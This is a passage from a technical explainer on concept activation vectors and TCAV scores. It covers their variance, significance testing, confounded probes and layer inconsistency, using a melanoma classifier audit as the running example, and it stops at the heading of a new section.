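Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, $w\cdot a$ is the sum of the products, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that ruler photographs get probabilities near 1 and random ones get probabilities near 0. The points where the probability is exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it, pointing to the concept side. The concept activation vector (CAV) is this perpendicular, usually scaled to length 1:

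$$v=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A probe with 50,176 weights can separate almost any 50 photographs from any other 50, so perfect accuracy on its training pictures is not evidence that it has learned the concept. Kim and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on held-out pictures. Probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while probes for objects and people were more accurate in later layers. High accuracy on held-out pictures shows only that the concept can be decoded from that layer. It does not show whether the concept affects the melanoma logit, which the probe never uses.

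There is a simpler way to get a CAV, which skips the probe and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a(x_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}a(r_j)$$

The $x_i$ are the $n$ concept examples and the $r_j$ are the $N$ random ones. If a layer had only two numbers, and the ruler photographs averaged (3, 1) and the random ones (2, 1), the CAV would be (1, 0). Computing this *difference of means* was about 46 times faster than fitting a logistic regression in tests that Wenkmann and Garreau cite. The original software instead fits a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default, which separates the two sets by a boundary with a wide margin on both sides.

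The comparison set does not have to be random. Kim and colleagues often used *relative* CAVs, for example comparing striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones. A relative CAV for rulers against ink would show whether the network responds more to rulers than to ink, but not whether it responds more to either than to bare skin.

### From the vector to a score

The CAV describes the network's activations, and the next step connects it to the class. For each photograph in the class under study, the auditor computes the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activation and multiplies it by the CAV:

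$$D(x)=\nabla_a z_c(x)\cdot v$$

This is the *concept sensitivity*, the rate at which the logit $z_c$ changes as the activation moves along $v$. A positive value means that a small step towards "ruler" would raise the melanoma logit for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs, $X_c$, with a positive value:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\lvert\{x\in X_c: D(x)>0\}\rvert}{\lvert X_c\rvert}$$

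A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every photograph towards the class. A score near 0 usually means that it pushes them away, but it can also mean that the concept has no effect on many of them, because a photograph with a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive.

Suppose a class has five photographs and the layer outputs two numbers for each. The table shows each photograph's gradient and its concept sensitivity for two nearly identical CAVs.

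| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (1, 0) | Sensitivity with CAV (1, 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −1) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| B | (0.2, 2) | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C | (−0.1, 3) | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| D | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| E | (−0.01, 1) | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| TCAV score | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two vectors differ by less than two degrees. In the difference-of-means example, this tilt would appear if a second set of random photographs averaged (2, 0.97) instead of (2, 1). The directional derivative for photograph E becomes positive, which raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. With a CAV of (1, 0.04), a tilt of 2.3 degrees, the derivative for C also becomes positive and the score is 1.0.

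The score gives A and D the same weight, although A's sensitivity is 50 times D's with the first CAV. Kim and colleagues note that another measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account. A small sensitivity can still keep its sign when the CAV changes. D's gradient points along the first CAV, so changing the CAV's second number doesn't affect D's sensitivity. C's sensitivity starts ten times further from zero than D's, but its sign flips much more easily because C's gradient is large in the direction in which the CAV tilts.

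At the layer just before the logits, the score can only be 0 or 1. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient is the same for every photograph, and all the sensitivities have the same sign. A score of 1.0 at that layer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### How much the vector varies

Another auditor with the same ruler photographs but different random ones will get a slightly different CAV. Kim and colleagues knew this and advised repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how fast the variation shrinks as the random sets grow. They measure it by adding up the variances of all the numbers in the CAV. For difference of means, the result is exact when the concept examples stay fixed:

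$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_r)}{N}$$

The numerator is the total variance of the random examples' activations. Doubling $N$ halves the variance of the CAV, as with any average. For logistic regression, they prove a similar result for large $N$:

$$\sqrt N\,(w_N-w_\infty)\to\mathcal N(0,\Omega)$$

Here $w_N$ is the probe's weight vector with $N$ random examples, $w_\infty$ is the vector it converges to as $N$ grows, and $\Omega$ is a fixed covariance matrix. The covariance of $w_N$ is therefore about $\Omega/N$. The proof requires the random examples to lie on all sides of the concept examples' average and to have few extreme activations. It also assumes that $w_N$ converges to a fixed direction, so the theorem gives the rate of convergence but doesn't prove convergence.

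The concept examples stay fixed throughout this analysis, and that matters when two auditors collect their own ruler photographs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, give the difference-of-means formula for the case where both sets vary:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_r)}{N}$$

where $\Sigma_c$ describes the concept examples. With 50 ruler photographs, 50 random ones and the same spread in both groups, even an unlimited supply of random photographs would only halve the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples, and larger sets generally made the CAV steadier. A larger set can still be a poor sample of the concept, which is a separate problem (the next section covers it).

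Wenkmann and Garreau tested their result on four kinds of data.

| Data | Models | Concepts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | ResNet-50 and several other image networks | Striped, zigzagged, dotted | Logit for "zebra" |
| Census records (UCI Adult) | A small network | Male, female | Income above $50,000 |
| Film reviews | A BERT classifier and the language model SmolLM2 | Positive, negative and neutral adjectives | Sentiment |
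| Photographs paired with text | CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | Striped, zigzagged, dotted | For CLIP, the match between a zebra picture and "a photo of a zebra" |

They increased the number of random examples, $N$, from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each size, each from its own random draw, then repeated the whole procedure ten times. They report that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as $1/N$ for every dataset and every method of computing the CAV. On the census data, they also varied the layer, the scaling of the activations, the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights, and the fitting algorithm. These choices changed how much the CAVs varied, but the variance still generally fell as $N$ grew. The random starting point of the fit had little effect.

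Their fitted curves support this less consistently than the summary suggests. Each curve has the form $A/N+B$, where $N$ is the number of random examples and $B$ is the variance that remains however many are used. The next table uses the curves for one ResNet-50 layer, averaged over the three concepts. If the variance fell exactly as $1/N$, going from 10 to 300 examples would divide it by 30.

| How the CAV is computed | Variance of the CAV divided by | Variance of the TCAV score divided by | Standard deviation of the score at $N=300$ |
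|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21 | 9.8 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 6.9 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| Linear SVM | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

Difference of means comes fairly close to the theory, but the SVM hardly improves, possibly because the software fits it with a randomised procedure, which would add its own variation. An auditor who keeps the software's default setting and adds random photographs may therefore gain very little.

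### Why the score can stay noisy

A steadier CAV gives steadier concept sensitivities. For one photograph with gradient $g$, the variance of the sensitivity is about $g^{\top}\Omega g/N$, so it falls at the same rate as the variance of the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau report that, to their surprise, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most of their settings as the CAV became steadier.

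Their explanation is that some photographs have a sensitivity close to zero and keep changing sign. Suppose the sensitivity varies around a true value of $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it comes out positive is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the sign is a coin toss however many random examples the auditor adds. If $\mu$ is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 1, the sign comes out positive 54% of the time with 100 random examples and 84% of the time with 10,000. Photographs near zero do settle in the end, but often far beyond any sample an auditor would collect.

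Adding melanoma photographs to the class doesn't reliably average out this noise. All the sensitivities in a run use the same CAV, so one tilt in the CAV can flip the signs of many sensitivities in the same direction, as it does for photographs C and E in the example.

The claim that the score's variance stays roughly constant is too strong for the ResNet-50 layer in the table. With difference of means, the score's variance fell to about a tenth of its starting value, although the CAV's fell further. With the SVM, the score levelled off at least partly because the CAV did, so photographs near zero cannot fully explain it. In a separate test by Schnoor and colleagues on photographs of birds, the variance of the class score fell with more examples for every method, including ordinary TCAV, but generally more slowly than $1/N$. An auditor should expect the score to settle more slowly than the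 CAV, and has to measure the difference.

The remaining noise can be large enough to reverse a finding. The concept "female" in the census model is close to what an auditor of a lending model would test. With an SVM and 300 random examples, the TCAV score for "female" at the first layer had a fitted variance of 0.073, or a standard deviation of 0.27. If the average score were 0.6, single runs of 0.4 and 0.8 would both be within one standard deviation of it, so a lender and its critic could each get a run that supported their position.

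### Many runs or one smooth count

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging. The auditor divides the random examples into $R$ separate sets, computes a CAV and a score $T_j$ from each, and reports the mean:

$$T_{\text{multi}}=\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}T_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(T_{\text{multi}})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_j)}{R}$$

They found that the variance of the average score kept falling as they split a fixed pool of 2,000 random photographs into more sets. They recommend using many runs of modest size to get a stable score. For a stable CAV, which a developer might need to remove a bias from a model, they recommend difference of means with as many random examples as possible.

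Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the examples makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They recommend computing one CAV from all the examples and replacing the count of positive signs with a smooth count:

$$\alpha\text{-TCAV}=\frac{1}{\lvert X_c\rvert}\sum_{x\in X_c}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{D(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of the photograph's sensitivity from one sample to the next, and $\kappa$ controls how sharp the count is. A photograph counts as almost 1 if its sensitivity is positive and large compared with $\tau(x)$, almost 0 if it is negative and equally large, and about a half if it is near zero. As $\kappa$ grows, the smooth count approaches the ordinary TCAV score. With $\kappa=1$, each term is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive, assuming every value was equally plausible beforehand.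 With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{R-1}$, the expected score equals that of an average over $R$ runs.

With difference of means, $\tau(x)$ is easy to estimate. The auditor takes the dot product of each example's activation and the photograph's gradient, which gives one number per example. $D(x)$ is the average for the concept examples minus the average for the random ones, and $\tau(x)$ is the usual standard error of that difference.

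In the five-photograph example, suppose that each of the CAV's two numbers has a standard deviation of 0.03 due to sampling. With $\kappa=1$, the smooth count is 0.70 for the first CAV and 0.84 for the tilted one. With $\kappa=0.5$, which corresponds to five runs, the counts are 0.73 and 0.82. The ordinary score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, so smoothing reduces the effect of the tilt without removing it. Photograph D still counts as 1 despite its tiny sensitivity, because the sign of that sensitivity is almost certain.

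Schnoor and colleagues' formulas also show the drawback of each remedy. The next table applies them to a single photograph and 400 examples, which the auditor can use in one run or split into 20 runs of 20. In the first case, the concept has a real but weak effect ($\mu/\sigma=0.1$), so the correct score is 1. In the second, it has no effect. Each cell gives the average score and its standard deviation.

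| Method | Weak positive effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 0.98 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.50 |
| Average of 20 runs | 0.67 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.11 |
| α-TCAV matched to 20 runs | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.09 |
| α-TCAV with $\kappa=1$ | 0.92 ± 0.13 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |

Averaging makes the result much more repeatable when the concept has no effect. When the concept has a weak effect, the average is repeatable but misleading, because a photograph that the concept does push towards "melanoma" scores only 0.67. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiment with 2,000 photographs could not reveal this problem because it measured only how much the average varied, not its value.

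The matched version of α-TCAV has the same pull towards 0.5 but less noise. Its variance is about a third lower than the average's when the concept has no effect, and Schnoor and colleagues prove that it is never higher, even for a whole class of photographs. The version with $\kappa=1$ mostly avoids the pull but remains noisy for neutral concepts. Under their model, its score for a photograph with no true sensitivity to the concept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples are used.

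Wenkmann and Garreau's averaging rule holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are independent. Schnoor and colleagues assume that the CAV is normally distributed and that its covariance is known. Their proof no longer guarantees the advantage when the covariance is estimated.

Schnoor and colleagues' test on real photographs was also narrower. It used one dataset of birds and a ResNet-18 with fixed lower layers and a newly trained top. They tested ten attributes in ten species with 40, 160 or 400 examples, computed 250 new CAVs for each setting, and repeated this for three trained networks. Variance was lowest for the matched version and highest for ordinary TCAV. The matched version ranked the concepts in almost the same order as averaging, so an auditor who only wants to know whether rulers matter more than ink may get the same answer from both.

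The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each score with the signs from a reference CAV built from many more examples. The version with $\kappa=1$ did best when the reference pooled all the birds, but the matched version was generally better when the reference gave each species equal weight. Both references are also concept vectors, so the test can't show which version comes closer to what the network does with the attribute.

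Much of the disagreement disappears if random photographs are plentiful. The pull towards 0.5 depends on the number of examples in each run, and the noise depends on the number of runs, so an auditor with enough pictures can reduce both by using many large runs. In the example, 20 runs of 400 would give 0.98 ± 0.03 for the weak effect. With difference of means, this takes little compute because each picture goes through the network only once. The choice matters more in medicine, where the comparison pictures may have to be skin photographs without rulers and the auditor may have only a few hundred. One CAV and a smooth count would then probably make better use of the data, provided the auditor also reports $\kappa$ and the score's uncertainty.

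### What the significance test establishes

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues run a t-test on the scores from their repeated runs. The test asks whether the average score, $\bar T$, differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain:

$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{d/\sqrt R}$$

Here $d$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $R$ is the number of runs. The test is two-sided, so a concept that consistently lowers the logit also passes. Kim and colleagues halve the usual significance threshold to correct for multiple tests. This correction would be too lenient for an auditor who tests 20 concepts at five layers.

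The test can catch unstable results. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras at one layer, and the test rejected it. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras. This is encouraging, but the researchers expected that result and had no independent record of what the network used.

A concept can pass the test even when its effect is small. Suppose 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then $t$ is about 3, and the concept passes easily, although it pushes barely more than half of the photographs towards the class. With ten runs, the same average and standard deviation give a $t$ of 0.4. Auditors choose the number of runs, so they can make almost any average other than exactly 0.5 significant by adding more runs. An audit report therefore needs to state the average score and its spread alongside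 the p-value.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the concept examples have anything in common. Each run uses new random photographs but the same concept photographs, so any peculiarity of the concept set affects every run. Suppose an auditor picks 50 photographs at random, calls them a concept, and computes difference-of-means CAVs at the layer before the logits. The average activation of those 50 will differ a little from that of all photographs by chance. If the auditor compares them with 500 fresh random sets of 50, the normal approximation implies that about 90% of such random "concepts" would pass. The percentage would be different at earlier layers, where the gradients vary between photographs, but the runs would still share the concept set.

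A better control is to replace the concept examples with many different random sets and record the average score for each. A real concept should score outside the range of these scores. The auditor should also draw the random photographs from a large pool. If 500 sets of 50 come from the same 1,000 photographs, each photograph appears in about 25 of them, and the runs are less independent than the t-test assumes.

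A concept that fails the test may still affect the classifier's output. If rulers strongly raised the melanoma logit in half of the photographs and strongly lowered it in the other half, the score would be 0.5 and the concept would fail the test. This could happen if the effect of a ruler depended on its design or on the patient's skin tone. The auditor can look for such a split by plotting the individual sensitivities before counting how many are positive.

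Repeating the runs cannot show whether a TCAV score reflects what the network relies on, so Kim and colleagues tested this separately. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a word printed on them, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then estimated how much each network relied on the words by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, both the picture's score and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable. The scores therefore matched the networks' behaviour in this small test, where the researchers knew both possible cues and could remove one.

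## Whether a concept vector represents the named concept

A CAV can be stable and still represent something other than the concept it is named after. If most of an auditor's ruler photographs come from one clinic, a probe may separate them from the random photographs by that clinic's lighting, and the auditor will label the resulting vector "ruler". Averaging over more random photographs would make the vector more stable, but it would still represent the lighting.

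### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do without learning its concept at all. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary logistic-regression probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as "horse".
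3. Train a second probe to separate those 50 false positives from the 50 horse-free photographs in step 1.
4. Test both probes on the same new photographs, 100 with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training pictures contain no horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing would give 50%, so their improvement over guessing was about three quarters as large as that of the ordinary probes. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together.

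High accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found its concept. Testing on held-out pictures guards against memorisation, but if horses usually stand in pastures, they will do so in the held-out pictures too, and a probe that detects pastures instead of horses can still score well.

The cosine similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy because the procedure itself makes the vectors similar. Both probes use the same 50 horse-free photographs, and the first probe selects the false positives, so its vector already separates the second probe's training set perfectly. Background also doesn't explain all the false positives. Those for "car" featured roads and buildings, but those for "dog" seemed to share the features of living animals. A probe that responds to fur is imprecise, but it is closer to representing "dog" than one that responds to grass.

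Maps of the image regions the probes relied on showed that the "building" probe often used the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky. An auditor of a skin classifier would want to know whether a "ruler" probe also relied on the corners, which are often dark in dermoscopic pictures.

A model that uses concept vectors can perform well even if the vectors don't represent the named concepts. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model replaces the end of a trained network with a simple classifier that receives only concept scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that replacing the concept vectors with the same number of random directions gave similar performance.

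### Why so many vectors fit the same photographs

For a standard picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed has 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells, or 100,352 numbers. To separate 50 concept pictures from 50 others, it is enough to solve

$$w\cdot a_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,100$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for picture $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a concept picture and −1 for any other. That is 100 equations with 100,353 unknowns. A solution exists for any labels at all, provided that the 100 activations, each extended by a constant 1, are linearly independent. The same thing happens with three points on a sheet of paper. Unless they lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two. Duplicate pictures with opposite labels would break the condition, but ordinary photographs rarely do, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable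 in training.

The equations leave 100,253 dimensions of freedom, so the photographs alone don't determine the vector. It also depends on the fitting procedure. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that two common optimisers produced clearly different weights from the same data.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows what the activations encode or only that the probe can learn the task. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

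A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have learned almost any labelling. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

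Later work disputes what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that assigning fixed random tags to words creates a trivial task, unlike real language, because the best model for it is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on such a control. Selectivity ranked it the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests ranked it the best. One explanation is that the activations encode which word is present, which is the information the control requires.

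Control tasks need adjusting for photographs. Words recur in text, so a probe can memorise their random tags and reuse them. A probe can't use random labels on individual photographs to predict the labels of new ones, so control accuracy would stay near 50% for any probe. An auditor needs to assign the random labels to a unit that recurs, such as the clinic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind for language models, where the suspected nuisance was a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, then checks that the real probe beats one trained on the shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did.

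To test a "ruler" probe, the auditor would shuffle the "ruler" labels within each clinic. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels did as well as the original probe, the original would probably be detecting clinics. The test works only for a confounder the auditor has thought of. Purely random labels would not expose a "car" probe that relies on roads, because roads predict cars but not random labels.

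### The layer

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested three further ways in which a CAV can depart from its label. One is that "ruler" may mean different things at different layers. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns an activation $a$ at an earlier layer into the activation at a later one. Two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same effect on the network only if

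$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

for every input. A single ReLU shows why this fails. Adding 1 to an input of 3 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves it at 0, so no fixed $v_2$ matches both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation requires $f$ to be linear apart from a part that repeats exactly along $v_1$, which is unlikely in a trained network. When they searched directly for the best-matching $v_2$ for "striped" in a ResNet-50, a mismatch remained. The ordinary concept vectors matched each other less well than that, but better than random ones.

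TCAV scores for the same concept can therefore conflict between layers. In a network trained on *Elements*, a set of synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at both. To see how common this is, the researchers counted how many layers had scores above the average for random vectors. Their consistency measure, which is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly, averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. Even splits were rare (5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet), but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

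They advise computing CAVs at several layers, because a test at one layer may show a concept influencing the output in the opposite direction from a test at the next. The auditor then has to report the results for every layer tested, since selective reporting would be another way to get a preferred answer.

### Related concepts

A vector may also represent other concepts along with the named one, which Nicolson and colleagues call *entanglement*. They trained networks on versions of Elements that differed only in how colour and shape were associated. When all combinations were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When only triangles could be red, the vectors became slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were nearly as similar as repeated vectors for a single concept. Mutually exclusive concepts often had negative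 similarities, so a "red" vector also represented "not blue" and "not green".

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on stripes and shape. When all combinations were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. The network classified all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles correctly, and the researchers conclude that it probably did not use red and that the score was a false alarm.

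That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Every red shape in the training data was a triangle, so the network could have learned to raise the triangle logit slightly for red and still classify triangles of other colours correctly. Its perfect accuracy shows that it did not need red to classify the shapes, but red could still have affected the logit.

In a skin audit, the concept vectors for "ruler" and "surgical ink" could be entangled if doctors tend to use both on suspicious moles. Nicolson and colleagues recommend tabulating the cosine similarities between all the concept vectors and comparing them with the relations the auditor expects. If the "ruler" and "surgical ink" vectors are very similar, a high score for one might be due to the other.

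### Position in the image

In a convolutional network, the CAV has a separate weight for every filter and every cell of the grid. If all the example rulers lie along the bottom of the picture, the vector may mean "ruler at the bottom". Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by computing the vector's strength at each cell:

$$S_{h,w}=\sqrt{\sum_k v_{k,h,w}^2}$$

When the example images had red objects only on the left, the resulting concept vectors had almost no strength on the right. Such a vector misses most of the network's response when the concept appears elsewhere in the image.

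Position information in a concept vector can also help an auditor. TCAV scores correctly reflected that a class defined as "striped triangles on the left" depended on location. The vector for "stripes on the left" got a high score, while scores for "stripes on the right" often did not differ from those of random vectors.

### The checks applied to a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied all three checks to a ResNet-50 they trained to detect melanoma. They tested 12 medical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and three possible shortcuts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 photographs.

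The researchers calculated TCAV scores for the medical concepts using two kinds of comparison photographs, and decided that they could not interpret either set of scores. Both sets agreed with medical opinion. The scores were mostly consistent across layers, and the irregular features that worry dermatologists counted towards "malignant". But with random comparison photographs, the probes were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with photographs that lacked the feature altogether, but the vectors for opposite concepts then tended to resemble each other. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity with only one other concept, "irregular vascular structures", probably because both used the same comparison photographs.

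Probes for the shortcuts were 80% to 90% accurate, and randomly flipping the example photographs to vary the shortcuts' position improved accuracy further. But the "ruler" vector scored above the random vectors at one layer and below them at a later one, even though the probes' accuracies at the two layers differed by less than a percentage point. The audit could not establish whether rulers made this classifier more or less likely to predict "malignant". It found weak evidence that dark corners had an effect.

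### The choice of photographs

The choice of example photographs can change the vector more than any setting of the method. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts in one scene classifier, one from each of two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes ranked pictures well, with an average AUROC of about 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

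Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Some of the difference could also be sampling noise, since two samples from one collection can give quite different vectors when the vectors have so many dimensions. An auditor can measure this noise by splitting each collection in half and comparing the two halves' vectors.

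Researchers advise choosing example pictures that resemble the model's training data. An outside auditor may not have those data, and matching them can reproduce their correlations. If rulers and ink appear together in both the training data and the audit set, the vector for each will partly represent the other. The researchers also recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. One explanation of the class "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and three other concepts, all harder to predict from the network's activations than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises the room by first recognising those objects.

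The comparison photographs matter as much as the concept photographs. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the non-concept examples, which are chosen rather arbitrarily. If the random photographs in the earlier difference-of-means example also showed skin, its vector of (1, 0) describes the ruler alone. If the auditor instead compares the same ruler photographs, which averaged (3, 1), with everyday photographs averaging (0, 3), the vector becomes (3, −2), which would still be labelled "ruler" but mostly describes the difference between skin and everything else. The paper also shows that a badly chosen vector can raise or lower TCAV scores, so the auditor should fix the comparison set before seeing any scores and publish it with the result.

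Taking both sets from the class under study, such as melanomas with rulers and melanomas without, narrows the comparison. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that genuine signs of the disease should then not influence the boundary, provided that both sets represent the class well. This condition is not met if doctors use rulers mainly on large melanomas.

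### Repairs to the vector

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes *pattern-based* CAVs, because a classifier's weights also serve to cancel signals unrelated to the concept. Suppose a layer outputs the two numbers

$$a=(s+d,\;d)$$

where $s$ is the ruler signal and $d$ is the lighting. A ruler changes only the first number, so the right direction is (1, 0). A classifier detects the ruler best by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives (1, −1), a vector 45 degrees off. For a concept that is simply present or absent, the pattern-based CAV is the difference of means. If lighting is the same on average in both groups, it points along (1, 0).

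If the ruler photographs are also brighter, however, the difference of means includes the brightness too. With an average difference of 1 in both $s$ and $d$, it becomes (2, 1), about 27 degrees from the correct direction. More photographs of the same kind will not correct this. In tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, difference of means worked well with few examples but did not become more accurate with more, apparently because a few counterexamples hardly change an average. So although difference of means gives the steadiest vector, that vector can also include whatever tends to accompany the concept.

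*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reduces disagreement between layers by merging their CAVs. It compresses the CAVs to a common size, trains a network to align them, merges them into one vector and translates that vector back to each layer. In GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers of the TCAV score for "dotted" in zebras fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But the training explicitly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, so the agreement is partly built in and is not evidence that the merged vector is right. The average score for "zigzagged" fell from 0.65, an apparent influence on "zebra", to 0.50, which indicates no influence, and the method does not establish which figure is correct. If a network does treat a concept such as rulers differently at different layers, merging the vectors hides the difference.

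Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained some probes with outlines of the object, so that the probes learned to place their evidence inside the outlines. Other probes use a single weight per filter wherever the feature appears, which reduces 100,352 weights to 2,048 and removes most of the dependence on position. To test whether the vectors relied on the object's surroundings, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. They also measured what share of the positive evidence lay on the object.

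| How the vector is computed | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Fitted to outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Logistic regression, one weight per filter | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, one weight per filter | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
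| Fitted to outlines, one weight per filter | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Using one weight per filter doesn't reduce accuracy and usually helps, so auditors of convolutional networks have little reason to avoid it, except for concepts defined by position, such as dark corners. Outlines help more against misleading backgrounds, but someone has to draw them, and they can't be used for concepts that have no outline, such as a patient's sex. No method did much better than guessing once the backgrounds changed, though part of that drop may come from using artificial pictures, as with the grey squares in deletion tests.

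The vectors may be better than they appear in the table. When the researchers computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, every method gave scores of about 70% for dog breeds and close to 50% for most other classes. An imperfect vector can evidently represent its concept well enough to identify the right classes, although vectors from several late layers failed to do so.

Another of their measures, robustness to flips, noise and similar edits, is easy to misread. It equals 1 minus the average of

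$$\frac{\lvert v\cdot\Delta a\rvert}{\lVert\Delta a\rVert}$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\Delta a$ is the change that the edit makes to the activation. All the methods scored between 0.90 and 1. In 100,352 dimensions, however, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change and would score about 0.997, better than most of the real vectors. A high score therefore doesn't show that a vector represents anything.

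An auditor can avoid much of this trouble if the shortcut can be added to a picture. Winkler and colleagues, for example, digitally inserted scale bars into photographs, which gives pairs that differ only in the scale bar. Averaging the change in activation from each original to its altered copy gives a vector in which the clinic, the lighting and the mole cancel exactly. The vector still depends on the scale bar's design and where the auditor placed it. The method also doesn't work for a concept such as the patient's sex, which an auditor can't simply add to a scan.

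## Whether the model uses a concept that a probe can find

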